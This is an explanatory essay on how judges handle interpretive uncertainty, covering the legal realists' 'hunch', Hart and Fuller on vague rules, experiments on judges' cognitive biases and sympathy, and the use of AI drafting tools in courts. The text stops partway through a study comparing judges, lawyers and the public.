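# AI assistance and judicial intuition when the law leaves room for judgment

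## What does a judge do when the law does not settle the case?

Judges resolve disputes by finding the facts and applying the law to them. In many disputes the law gives a single answer that any competent judge will reach. In others, a judge can read every statute and earlier decision correctly and still face two or more answers that a careful lawyer could defend. This is called interpretive uncertainty. Judges deal with it partly by trained intuition, a sense of how the case should come out that arrives before the reasons, and partly by reasoning that they can set out in writing. Courts in several countries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools that search, summarise and draft, and whose output is almost entirely text.

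Interpretive uncertainty is different from doubt about the facts. A judge may be unsure whether a traffic light was red, which is a matter for witnesses and cameras, even though the law on red lights is clear. Interpretive uncertainty is also different from not having found the controlling decision yet, which more research will fix. Philosophers disagree about whether interpretive uncertainty can always be resolved. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, held that even a hard case has a right answer, which a judge with enough time and skill would find. The dispute makes little difference to a working judge, because able colleagues will still disagree about which answer is right.

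### Words, precedents and gaps

The most familiar source of uncertainty is a vague word. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) asked his readers to imagine a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids automobiles, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart thought that people could not communicate with a general word unless it had some standard instance about which nobody has doubts. Around that core of settled meaning is what he called a penumbra of cases that share some features with the standard instance but lack others.

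Deduction fails in the penumbra because the rule does not determine whether its words cover the case. If no vehicles may enter the park, a judge can deduce that a particular thing may not enter only once it has been classed as a vehicle. Hart wrote that someone must "take the responsibility of deciding" whether the word applies. He was willing to grant that a sound decision of this kind rests on some idea of what the law ought to be.

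Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, traces the example, probably correctly, to *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case in which the Supreme Court held that an airplane was not a vehicle under a federal statute against moving stolen vehicles across state lines. Schauer also discusses the 1958 reply to Hart by Lon Fuller, an American law professor. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without asking what the rule is for. If he was right, doubt can arise even in Hart's core. The two also disagreed about what a judge should do when in doubt. Hart thought the judge had an open choice, rather like a legislator's, while Fuller thought the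 judge should look for the rule's purpose, which ought to confine the judge more. Schauer suspects that it does so more in theory than in practice.

*Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) reports an online experiment with 96 American state and federal judges. One group saw only the word "vehicle" and a list of 25 objects. All of them counted a bus as a vehicle, and about half counted a canoe. Law students and members of the public split in much the same way, so legal training had not removed the doubt. The other judges received either a dictionary definition of "vehicle" or data on how newspapers and websites use the word. Tobia replaced "vehicle" with an invented word in both, so that these judges could not rely on their own sense of it. Nearly every judge with the definition classed canoes, bicycles and airplanes as vehicles, while nearly every judge with the usage data excluded them.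 The judges were classifying objects rather than deciding cases, and each group had only about thirty members. Still, the aid they received largely determined their answers.

Precedents, the earlier decisions that bind or guide a court, produce uncertainty when they support different outcomes. Hart quotes the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's phrase for this, "competition of opposite analogies". Suppose one court let an electric wheelchair into the park and another kept a moped out. An electric bicycle is quiet and fairly slow, like the wheelchair, and people ride it for fun, like the moped. Both precedents are good law, and neither establishes which similarity matters.

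Sometimes the law gives a judge nothing to apply because the people who wrote it never thought of the problem. *Richards v. United States* (1962) arose from an airliner crash in Missouri after alleged negligence by federal officials in Oklahoma. Congress had made the government liable under the law of the place where the negligence occurred, but had not made clear whether that meant only Oklahoma's accident law or also its rules for choosing between its own law and another state's. The Supreme Court had to decide, though it remarked that Congress "apparently did not explicitly consider" the matter.

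### Rules and standards

Much legal uncertainty is deliberate. Lawmakers can write a rule, which fixes the result once someone has established the stated facts, or a standard, which asks the judge to weigh the circumstances. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) illustrates the difference with driving. A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule, so a driver going 66 has broken the law whatever the conditions. A law that requires people to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, and to apply it a court must consider the weather, the traffic and the road. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a court gives a standard its content afterwards.

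Most law lies somewhere between rules and standards. If courts excuse drivers who speed to get a sick friend to hospital, and keep accepting new excuses, the speed limit becomes more like a standard. Precedent moves standards toward rules. Korobkin imagines a law that landlords must provide "habitable" apartments. If one court finds that an apartment without heat is not habitable, and later courts treat that finding as settled, the standard now contains a small rule. Whether insects or a leaking roof make an apartment uninhabitable remains open.

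A multi-factor test is a standard that lists what a judge should consider. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California*, the court decided that a contract clause freeing a service provider from liability for its own negligence is unenforceable when it offends public policy, and it named six features that bear on that question. A judge can learn from the list what to look at, but not how much each feature weighs, so the list alone does not settle a case in which three features are present and three are absent.

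The law leaves the most room for judgment when it expressly gives the choice to the judge. An American federal judge, for example, may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. Appeals courts overturn such rulings only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore make opposite rulings on the same gruesome photograph, and an appeals court could uphold both.

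How often the law leaves a case open depends on which cases one looks at. People with a clear case against them tend to settle or never get sued, so the disputes that reach court are not typical. Karl Llewellyn, a law professor and leading American legal realist, wrote that litigated cases bear the same relation to the mass of ordinary dealings "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life". Schauer quotes this line to show that at least one realist knew his evidence was skewed. Among cases that reach an appeals court, the room for disagreement looks large. In *Measuring how much judges matter for case outcomes*, Copus and Hübert (2025) used machine learning to estimate that the result depends on which judges hear the appeal in at least 38% of cases in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. That is not the share of cases that the law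 leaves open, since judges can also disagree because one of them has made an error or has let politics override a clear text.

### Intuition and deliberation

Psychologists have long described thinking as an interplay of intuition and deliberation. An intuitive judgment comes quickly, without steps the person could report. *Hunches that matter*, a paper on intuition in medicine, cites a definition under which such a judgment can be accurate, provided that the person has had enough exposure to the field. Deliberation is slow, stepwise reasoning that the person can follow and check. A judge uses intuition when she reads about an apartment with insects and a leaking roof and feels at once that nobody should have to live there, and she deliberates when she goes through the lease, the housing code and earlier habitability cases.

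*Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* describes the traditional account of reasoning and then tests part of it. In that account, intuition supplies a fast default answer, deliberation can override it, and only deliberation has access to the rules of logic and probability. Later experiments cast doubt on the claim that only deliberation has this access. Under time pressure, or with a memory task to distract them, people still give many of the answers that researchers used to credit to deliberation. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* describes studies in which people answered quickly and then had a chance to think again. The great majority of those who ended with the analytical answer had given it the first time. The psychologist Wim De Neys reviewed the evidence in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* (2023) and found no solid basis for the idea that each process produces its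 own kind of answer.

The common picture of a logical mind correcting a biased gut is too simple. Deliberation also has several jobs, which *Defining deliberation for dual-process models of reasoning* separates into controlling a response, generating one, justifying one, and regulating the process as a whole. Justifying matters most for judges. *The Dual Process model* describes a recent model in which two intuitions may compete, and deliberation is more likely to overturn the leading one when they are of similar strength. If deliberation fails to overturn it, the person spends the effort on finding a good justification for it.

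Most of this research on fast and slow thinking uses short puzzles with a known correct answer. Hard cases have no such answer, so the findings apply only loosely to courts. They do make it plausible that a judge uses both kinds of thinking in the same decision, and that slow thinking may test the judge's first impression or merely justify it. The legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s made a similar point when they wrote about the judge's "hunch".

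### From the file to the opinion

An appeals judge learns about a case mainly from documents. In the American federal courts, these are the record, which contains the filings, transcripts and exhibits from the trial court, and the briefs, in which each side's lawyers argue for a result and cite authority for it. The briefs largely determine which questions the court considers, since a court will seldom decide a point that neither side raised. Law clerks, usually recent law graduates who work for one judge for a year or two, check the citations and look for what the lawyers missed. A clerk often also writes a bench memorandum, a summary of the case that may recommend an outcome.

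By the time of oral argument, if the court holds one, a judge will usually have a tentative view. The three judges on the panel then confer in private and take a provisional vote. One judge in the majority writes the opinion, often starting from a clerk's draft, and circulates it to the others, who may join it, ask for changes or write separately. Occasionally a judge changes sides at this stage. The panel also decides whether to publish the opinion, and only a published opinion binds later panels. The reasons for a decision can therefore be written weeks after a judge forms a view of the case, and by someone else.

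Trial judges work alone and much faster. They may rule on a piece of evidence in seconds, with a sentence of explanation or none. In some countries, heavy caseloads leave even less time. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day, in addition to issuing procedural orders. Many of the files run to hundreds of pages and differ in only a few details. Ferrari, a federal judge in Brazil, and her co-authors present this load as a main reason for the country's early interest in AI.

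### What an AI assistant does

The tools at issue are built on language models, which are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Developers train a model on a vast body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. It composes a new answer each time instead of retrieving an existing document, as a search engine does, and the same request can produce different text. It can also produce a statement of law or a citation that looks right but is false. Courts have older AI systems too, which sort cases or predict outcomes from past data but do not write text.

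An AI assistant for judges is a language model that a judge uses to search, summarise, propose an answer or draft text. Some judges use general products such as ChatGPT or Claude, and some courts build their own, as the state court of Rio de Janeiro did with Assis. Ferrari and colleagues describe judges using such tools to summarise long files, compare the parties' arguments, spot inconsistencies in testimony, prepare questions for expert witnesses and draft decisions. In China, court software finds similar past cases and in some places drafts a judgment, which amounts to proposing a result.

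Clerks already do much of this work, but a trial judge with no clerk can now have a memorandum and a draft within minutes, before forming any view of the case. An assistant that has only the file works from what somebody wrote down, whereas a judge can talk a case over with a clerk who sat through the hearing and saw the witnesses.

AI tools can easily handle a judge's articulable reasons, those the judge can put into words and defend from accepted legal materials. They handle situational judgment, a trained grasp of what the particular case calls for, less easily because part of it is hard to put into words at all. Do these tools therefore shift judges toward articulable reasons and away from their sense of the case? If so, are courts better for it because the losing side can see and contest the real grounds of the decision, or worse because the decision loses something that made it fit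 the case?

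## What did the legal realists mean by a judge's hunch?

When Joseph Hutcheson, later a federal trial judge in Texas, began practising law around 1900, he held a view of judging that critics came to call formalism, a label some researchers now give to language models. On this view, a judge applies a legal rule to the facts and deduces the result, and the written opinion reports that deduction. The legal realists, a loose group of American law professors, lawyers and judges, thought this misdescribed what judges do. They held that considerations outside the legal materials account for much of how judges decide cases, and Hutcheson gave them their most famous word for this, the "hunch".

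Hutcheson (1929), in *The Judgment Intuitive*, recalled hearing a learned judge say, after a difficult trial, that he would brood over the case and wait for his hunch. Hutcheson was young then, and his teachers had described the judge's mind as a "cold logic engine", so he took the remark for a poor joke. After eighteen years as a lawyer and eleven as a judge, he worked the same way.

### Study, brooding and the search for a ground

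Hutcheson modelled his account on Judge Bridlegoose, a comic character in François Rabelais's novels. Bridlegoose carefully reads every paper in a case, piles the two sides' documents at opposite ends of a table, and then throws dice. Hutcheson said he did the same, but without the dice. He read and reread both sides' evidence and arguments and tried to make sense of the conflicting legal passages they relied on. If the case then seemed clear, he decided it more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. If it turned on a very fine point of law or fact, he reviewed all the material, thought about it, let his imagination play and waited for the hunch, "that intuitive flash of understanding" that connects question and decision.

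Hutcheson looked for a legal ground only after he had his hunch. He wrote that a judge goes through the legal categories that might apply, directly or by analogy, and picks the one that will support the result. A judge who cannot find a category that at least seems to fit will feel uncomfortable, because he must not appear arbitrary. Sometimes he must almost invent a category, but he can never invent one entirely, since any new category has to fit among the older ones.

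Ship collisions were among Hutcheson's best examples of the hunch at work. Each crew swears to its own ship's version, and he had found that the smartest liars often made the most satisfactory witnesses. So the judge reconciles what testimony he can and replays the collision in his mind, with each ship where its crew put it, looking for gaps. If the replay fails, he repeats it until a hunch suggests an arrangement in which everything fits. *Intuition*, a chapter of the book *The Legal Mind*, describes a collision case that Hutcheson heard in 1928. The *Hornby Castle* swung too wide while passing a barge in the Houston ship channel, nearly ran aground and hit an oncoming ship, the *Cody*. Nobody disputed the facts. The *Cody*'s lawyer blamed the *Castle*'s pilot for not doing what he had signalled. The *Castle*'s lawyer argued that, by custom, a ship in danger was released from earlier signals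 and the other ship had to avoid it. Hutcheson ruled that when rights conflict, the fault lies with whoever irresponsibly created the danger. The chapter assumes that he reached this ruling through a hunch, which is plausible, though only he could have known.

In the collision cases, the hunch clearly follows study, and the judge can reject it if the reconstruction does not fit the testimony. Hutcheson was less firm about whether the law could defeat a hunch. He wrote that a judge should decide a hard case only when he has the feeling, whether or not he can give reasons that will "pass jural muster". He also spoke warmly of judges who decided soundly but wrote dull opinions, and whose decisions were upheld on appeal, though hardly ever for the reasons they had given. Those decisions had good legal grounds, but someone other than the judge had to find them.

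According to Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, Hutcheson explained in 1961 that he had meant a judge may use every lawful means to support a result. He rejected many readers' interpretation that judges may do as they feel, and said he had never claimed a right to disregard all the applicable precedents because abstract justice seemed to favour the other side.

Hutcheson's evidence was mainly his own experience, and people are not very good at reporting how they think. His article cites the psychologist William James's remark that once we have a conclusion, we have forgotten most of the steps that led to it. A hunch may therefore contain a good deal of legal reasoning that the judge no longer remembers doing.

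Psychologists distinguish quick intuition from "insight", an unexpected solution that comes when no ready answer exists or several conflict. *Intuition* finds both abilities in Hutcheson's account. His rulings in plain cases look like quick intuition, whereas the hunch that comes after long brooding is closer to insight. Berger (2013), in *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch*, discusses researchers who define intuition as recognizing a pattern stored in memory. She points out that such a memory can mislead a judge, but can also show a problem from an angle nobody had considered.

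### Frank on the judge's personality

Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, accepted Hutcheson's description as roughly true of all judges and then asked where the hunches come from. "Whatever produces the judge's hunches makes the law," he wrote in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). Legal rules can prompt a hunch and help the judge check it. Other writers had pointed to a judge's politics and economic views, but Frank thought these categories too crude. A judge may have had good or bad experiences with blonde women, plumbers, Southerners or men with beards, and a witness's cough or accent may bring back a memory that affects how much of the testimony the judge hears and believes.

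Frank cited a survey of the New York City magistrates' court from 1914 to 1916. One magistrate heard 546 people charged with intoxication and discharged one; another heard 673 and found 531 not guilty. In vagrancy cases, the share discharged ranged from 4.5% to 79%, depending on the magistrate. Some magistrates may have sat in rougher districts, so the figures do not isolate the effect of personality, but it is hard to believe that differences in their cases explain gaps this large. Publication of the comparative tables later stopped because the results were so disconcerting.

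Frank cared most about trials, where the facts are in dispute. A witness's memory is unreliable, and so is the judge's memory of the witness. In a staged quarrel at a Berlin university seminar, even the most accurate observer got about a quarter of the details wrong. Frank also thought that a trial judge often settles on the facts and the rule together, in one impression, rather than finding the facts first and then picking the rule. He believed an appeals court can seldom tell if the trial judge believed the wrong person, because it reads only a transcript.

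### Llewellyn on situation sense

Karl Llewellyn agreed that reasons often come after results. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) he wrote that a person reaches a decision either by a sudden leap or by trying out possibilities until one appeals, and only later works out a justification to test the result and make it persuasive. He was much more hopeful than Frank about what guides the leap. He thought that experienced lawyers learn to recognise a type-situation, a recurring kind of dispute, and to feel what result would work for it. He called this situation sense.

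An example from another realist, Herman Oliphant, shows what he had in mind. Courts tended to find a way to enforce a promise by the seller of a business not to compete with the buyer, and a way to strike down an employee's promise not to compete with a former employer. The difference makes sense to anyone who knows commerce, because the buyer has paid for customers whom the seller could take back, while the employee may have no other way to earn a living. A judge who had only a general rule about promises would miss it.

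Llewellyn named three controls on a judge's individual urges: legal doctrine, the craft of the judicial office, and a rightness "largely to be felt and found" in the type of situation. Other lawyers share judges' training and can work through a case the same way before the court does, so he believed they could predict most appeals reasonably well. He also wanted judges to describe the type-situation in their opinions as accurately as they could, so he expected them to put their situation sense partly into words.

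*Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors in Common Law Adjudication* calls the 1960 book a substantial retreat from Llewellyn's radicalism of the 1930s. Rohan, in an article also called *The Common Law Tradition*, asked whether situation sense was merely subjectivism under another name. The worry is fair, because the decision depends on which type of situation the judge sees. Suppose a man runs a restaurant under a chain's name and promises not to open a rival when he leaves. He owns a business, like the seller, but he could lose his livelihood, like the employee, so two equally well-trained judges might classify him differently.

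Frank complained that Llewellyn and his allies, whom he called "rule skeptics", studied almost nothing but the upper courts. Frank called himself a "fact skeptic". But he conceded that where the facts are fixed, able lawyers guess the outcome correctly most of the time, so he and Llewellyn disagreed less about appeals than their tone suggests.

### Reaching a decision and justifying it

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished the process of discovery, by which a judge arrives at a conclusion, from the process of justification, by which the conclusion is tested. He was answering an argument that can be drawn from the realists' description, that if a hunch produced a result, the law did not justify it. Anderson (1992), in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making*, recounts his main example. A scientist writes a thousand chemical combinations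 on slips of paper, draws one from a hat and announces a vaccine against cancer. Her method of choosing it is ridiculous, but only tests can show whether the vaccine works. Wasserstrom thought the realists had been describing discovery while the formalists had been describing justification.

The judge in the earlier example feels at once that the apartment with the leaking roof is unfit to live in. If a binding precedent holds that a leaking roof makes an apartment uninhabitable, her ruling for the tenant is legally correct, even though the feeling came before she read the precedent. If a statute exempts the building, the same ruling is wrong, however strong the feeling was. The short argument fails because the law determines whether her ruling is correct in both cases.

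Wasserstrom's distinction is less clearly useful when the law is open. Suppose the housing code and the earlier cases would support a careful opinion for either side. The judge could also have justified the opposite ruling, so her reasons do not explain why the tenant won. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the Supreme Court justice whom the realists most admired, had made the point in an essay: "You can give any conclusion a logical form." Neil MacCormick, a Scottish legal philosopher, tried to limit the judge's choice. If two rulings could each be deduced from some rule, he wanted the judge to compare their consequences and how consistently and coherently they fit the existing law. These tests will eliminate some rulings, but able judges weigh consequences differently.

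The comparison with science also slightly overstates how independently judges test their hunches. The results of a vaccine trial on patients do not depend on the scientist's opinion of her vaccine, but a judge tests her own hunch and chooses the authorities to test it against. The losing side's lawyers, her colleagues and an appeals court provide some independent scrutiny.

Zenon Bankowski, another legal philosopher, objected that discovery and justification cannot be separated so neatly, since nobody would say that the scientist had discovered a vaccine before the tests. Anderson adds that this was close to the realists' own view. Frank had written that a person who cannot connect a conclusion to acceptable premises will reject it, "unless he is arbitrary or mad". Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, proposes to separate reasons, acts and processes in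 both discovery and justification. This makes it easier to see that the same reason can belong to both, as when the leaking roof first moves the judge and she also cites it in her decision.

How a judge reached a decision can matter however good the opinion is. A judge who takes a bribe and then writes a flawless opinion has still wronged the loser. Silveira contrasts Joseph Raz, for whom it is enough that people do what a rule requires, even by chance, with Dworkin, who thought that in very hard cases we should ask whether the person decided responsibly. Where the law is open, it requires no single result that a judge could reach by luck, so Dworkin's question seems the better one.

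### What the critics said

Hart's main complaint was that legal theory tended either to ignore the uncertainty of rules or to exaggerate it. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that law could not exist unless large numbers of people could apply general rules to themselves without asking an official. Plain cases come up constantly. Even under a standard as loose as a "fair rate" for a public service, some prices are so high or so low that nobody would argue about them.

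Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, replies that most realists never said that all law was uncertain. They were writing about cases that people actually litigate, especially on appeal, and Hutcheson said openly that he decided plain cases by rule of thumb. Frank needs a different defence, because he thought that even under a perfectly clear rule, such as which side of the road to drive on, the outcome was uncertain if witnesses disagreed about what happened. He was probably right about contested trials, but that doesn't mean drivers are unsure which side to drive on.

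Hart also attributed to the realists the theory that "law" simply means a prediction of what courts will do. On that theory, a judge looking for the law would be trying to predict her own decision, which is absurd. Leiter thinks this objection "rendered Realism a philosophical joke" but is mistaken, because the realists were describing how judges decide, not defining a concept. Frank, at least, had given Hart some excuse by offering a definition of law in 1930, though he later called doing so a blunder.

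Leiter also blames Frank's fame for the popular belief that realists thought judges do whatever they like. He argues that the realists shared the claim that judges respond primarily to the facts of the case. Dagan (2024), in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism*, objects that Leiter understates how much uncertainty the realists found in official legal sources, and that realism was never only a description of judges. Hutcheson supports Dagan on the last point, because he wrote both that judges look for categories that will produce a proper result and that they ought to.

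The most serious charge against the realists is that they licensed bias. Frank quotes the jurist John Salmond, who argued that any freedom to weigh the merits of the particular case also exposes the judge to "all the perverting impulses of his emotional nature". Salmond expected strict rules to prevent more injustices than they caused. Frank answered that these impulses operate anyway, and do more harm when judges pretend to apply rules mechanically. He wanted judges to study their own prejudices and publish the actual grounds of their decisions. His argument for openness is good, but his remedy is limited by his own claim that some biases are hidden even from the people who have them. A judge who doesn't know that she dislikes men with thick glasses cannot disclose it.

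### Intuition as practical wisdom

Recent writers have returned to Aristotle for a better account of the hunch. Ralli connects it with *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. In one of his examples, from a study of doctors, a patient met the official criteria for major depression, but the doctor felt that something in the story was wrong. The feeling gave the doctor a reason to keep looking, though it was not a diagnosis. Ralli argues that judicial intuition is best understood in the same way, as a "locator" that shows where work is needed. A good intuition may lead the judge to the right part of the problem even if it is wrong about the answer.

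Several judges describe something similar. Anthony Kennedy, then a Supreme Court justice, said in 2005 that judges make quick judgments like everyone else, which is fine if the judgment is "just a beginning point". He said the judge must then put the reason into words, ask whether it is logical, fair and lawful, and start over if it is not. Eric Runesson, a justice of the Swedish Supreme Court, has written that a judge may drop or adjust a first opinion after testing it through structured reasoning. In *United States v. Reyes* (1996), an appeals court admitted that its "judicial intuition" had made the result look obvious, but still explained its reasoning at length because writing can expose a mistaken intuition.

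Ralli also cites a review of American opinions that mention intuition, which concluded that even a wise person cannot put all of a judgment into words. A judge who follows Kennedy's advice may therefore find that she cannot adequately defend a sound first view in words, and the advice does not cover that case. It is also unclear how often judges follow the advice, since these are public statements by people with good reason to present themselves as careful. Experiments on sitting judges measure more directly how often they correct a first impression.

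## When can a judge's intuition be trusted?

Kennedy and Runesson described how they check a first impression, but judges can report only the checks they notice themselves making. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), the law professors Guthrie and Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Wistrich gave judges problems to solve instead. They applied the traditional account of fast and slow thinking to judges. In their intuitive-override model, judges begin with the hunch that the realists described, but careful reasoning can restrain it, as the formalists believed. They suspected that judges often don't override the hunch.

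Trial judges resolve about 98% of the cases in American courts. Only about 1% of filings in the federal trial courts end in a reversal on appeal, so a trial judge's mistaken impression will usually stand.

### Three trick questions

In June 2006 the three researchers gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to trial judges at a conference in Florida. Shane Frederick, who studies decision making, had designed it to measure whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people think at once of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball must cost five cents. The other two questions, about machines and lily pads, are also short and misleading.

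The 252 judges who answered all three questions made up nearly half of Florida's circuit judges. They averaged 1.23 correct answers, slightly more than students at the University of Michigan (1.18) and fewer than students at Harvard (1.43) or MIT (2.18). About 31% answered none correctly, and 15% answered all three correctly. On the bat-and-ball question, 28% gave the correct price and 69% said ten cents.

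The judges who said ten cents were also more confident. On average, they guessed that 91% of their colleagues would get the question right, while the judges who answered correctly guessed 65%. The gap was smaller on the second question and not statistically significant on the third. Still, this is a problem for Kennedy's advice to treat a quick judgment as a beginning, because a judge is least likely to look further when the answer seems obvious.

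The test involves simple arithmetic, and judges presumably take more care in court than over puzzles at a conference. Guthrie and colleagues also treated every right answer as a product of deliberation, although later research on quick answers suggests that some of these judges may have seen the solution immediately. Years on the bench had almost no relation to the scores, which isn't very surprising, since judging gives little practice with puzzles like these.

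### Damages, barrels and hindsight

The same researchers had also given judges problems closer to their daily work. Two tested anchoring, the pull of a first figure on a later judgment. In one, a delivery truck hit a schoolteacher, who lost his right arm, and the judges had to decide on his compensation. The researchers told 37 judges that the teacher's lawyer had asked for a significant payment at a failed settlement conference, and told another 38 that the lawyer had demanded $10 million. Judges who saw no figure awarded $808,000 on average, while those who saw the $10 million demand awarded $2.21 million. Some very large awards account for much of the gap, but the median award also rose, from $700,000 to $1 million.

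A lawyer's demand might contain some information about the injury, though the judges knew they should ignore it, but the $75,000 figure in the other experiment contained none. Federal courts can hear an ordinary dispute between citizens of different states only if more than that amount is at stake, and the defendant in a similar accident case asked the court to dismiss the claim as too small. All but two judges thought the request had no merit. Yet the 50 judges who had ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, while 66 judges who had never seen it awarded $1,249,000. A judge cannot look up what an arm is worth, so she has little to compare with a number that somebody has just mentioned.

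A third experiment adapted an 1863 English case in which a barrel fell from a warehouse and injured a passerby. The researchers told federal magistrate judges that the warehouse's workers secured one barrel in a thousand carelessly, and that a carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time, compared with 1% for a properly secured one. They then asked the judges how likely it was that carelessness had caused the accident.

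Suppose the workers lift 100,000 barrels. Of the 100 they secure badly, 90 fall, and of the 99,900 they secure properly, 999 fall. Carelessness explains only 90 of the 1,089 falling barrels, or 8.3%. About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%, apparently because they mistook the 90% figure for the answer. The judges did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem, but the judges had only four ranges to choose from, so some may have guessed correctly.

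Judges usually learn how an event turned out before they decide whether somebody should have foreseen it, which exposes them to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that what happened was predictable. In one experiment, judges read about a trial court that had punished a prisoner for repeatedly filing a hopeless lawsuit. The researchers told each judge one of three results of the prisoner's appeal and asked which result had been most likely. Of the judges told that the appeals court had upheld the punishment, 81.5% said upholding it had been the most likely result, compared with 27.8% of those told that the court had cancelled it. An appeals court's ruling is some evidence of how appeals courts tend to rule, so the judges were not being entirely unreasonable, but one ruling can hardly justify so large a difference.

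The judges resisted hindsight in a case about a police search. An officer outside a rock concert thought he smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked BMW. Some judges had to decide whether to grant him a warrant to search the trunk. Others had to decide whether to admit the evidence after he had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that day. In the first group, 23.9% found that the officer had good enough grounds for a search, compared with 27.7% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

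Guthrie and colleagues suggested that search law has so many detailed rules that judges realise they cannot rely on a feeling. People make a similar adjustment with arithmetic. If a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, the numbers look awkward enough that people work out the answer, and they do better than on the bat-and-ball problem. Guthrie and colleagues also noted that they had asked judges for a ruling in the search case but only for a prediction in the prisoner's case. Their experiments cannot separate the two explanations, but both imply that a judge's task affects how far she trusts her first impression.

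### Sympathy for a litigant

Sympathy is harder to classify as an error than anchoring or hindsight bias, because a feeling about the people involved may belong to the situational judgment that Llewellyn valued. *Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) reports six experiments on about 1,800 American and Canadian judges. The judges read short cases in which the law was unclear or left them a good deal of room. Each case had versions that differed in who one of the parties was, and each judge saw one version.

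In the largest experiment, 508 judges considered a case in which a Peruvian man had pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport. They had to decide whether this amounted to forging an identification document. In one version, the man wanted to earn money for a liver transplant for his nine-year-old daughter. In the other, a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen its money. His motive was not part of the offence, but 44% of the judges ruled against the father and 60% against the man hired by the cartel.

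A judge may properly consider motive when choosing a sentence. The federal judges in this experiment could act on their sympathy for the father by giving him a shorter sentence, and they did, but it also affected how they read the law.

In one experiment, Minnesota judges considered a city that strip-searched everyone who entered its jail. A former detainee argued that the whole policy was unconstitutional, so the ruling would affect every future detainee. When he was a 19-year-old student arrested at a protest over tuition fees, 84% of the judges ruled against the city, but only 50% did when he was a robber who had attacked a shop clerk with a razor blade. When the detainee sued on behalf of a class, the figures were 65% and 51%. The reminder that the ruling would cover others seems to have reduced the student's advantage, though the statistical evidence for the reduction is weak. An earlier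 version of the experiment, with 53 Ohio appeals judges, did not find that judges favoured the more sympathetic detainee. They were somewhat less favourable to an arrested nun than to an armed robber, but the difference could easily have been chance.

Judges' sympathy for a debtor affected their decisions even on a familiar question. Researchers asked 201 bankruptcy judges, more than half of those then sitting, whether to cancel a $3,276 credit card debt that the bank called fraudulent. The judges had decided questions like this hundreds of times. When the debtor had run up the debt on a spring break holiday, 32% cancelled it, compared with 52% when the debtor had been caring for a mother with cancer.

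In a case about a drug test at work, 44% of the judges admitted the evidence when the drug was marijuana and 55% when it was heroin. The difference was statistically clear only after the researchers dropped a group of judges who had read a version with less heroin in it. Like the BMW case, this one involved the law of searches, but the judges had to apply a loose test of whether the worker's job was dangerous to others. The contrast fits the idea that detailed rules protect judges better than vague ones, although the two cases differ in other ways.

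Wistrich and colleagues concluded that their results support a "tame" version of legal realism, in which judges follow clear law and are influenced by their feelings only when the law is uncertain. The experiments tested only half of that claim, because none of them asked a judge to defy a clear rule. Wistrich and colleagues doubted that the judges knew their feelings were influencing them. A judge probably thought about the statute's wording and purpose, as usual, and found the arguments for the father a little more convincing. Most of the judges would apparently have ruled the same way in either version of the passport case, since the two groups' rulings differed by only sixteen percentage points.

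In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepted that liking or disliking someone can sway a legal ruling but thought the contrast between heart and head was a false choice. The experiments tested only general feelings of approval or disapproval, but emotion can affect judging in other ways. For example, a judge alarmed by an injury may read the medical evidence more carefully.

The English judge Patrick Devlin wrote that when two results are almost equally defensible, only an inhumane judge could put the merits out of mind. He has a point about the individual case, but a reading of a statute applies to everyone. If pasting in a false visa is not forgery when the father does it, it is not forgery when someone working for the cartel does it either. The feeling that the father deserves better is a good reason to give him a light sentence, but a poor reason to read the statute that way.

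### Judges, lawyers and the public

The judges in *Heart Versus Head* showed hardly any sign of political bias. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) tested for it directly by comparing 253 state judges with 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Everyone rated a few statements about equality and the role of government, which placed them on two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They also rated the dangers of things like global warming and legal marijuana, and decided two cases as if they were judges.

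In one case, a statute forbade people to leave "junk" or "other debris" in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half of the participants were told that the defendants were aid workers who had left the water for people crossing the border illegally, and the rest that they were construction workers who meant to drink it while building a border fence. The researchers expected that people who resented illegal immigration would find the aid workers guilty of littering and excuse the builders, and that people with the opposite outlook would do the reverse.

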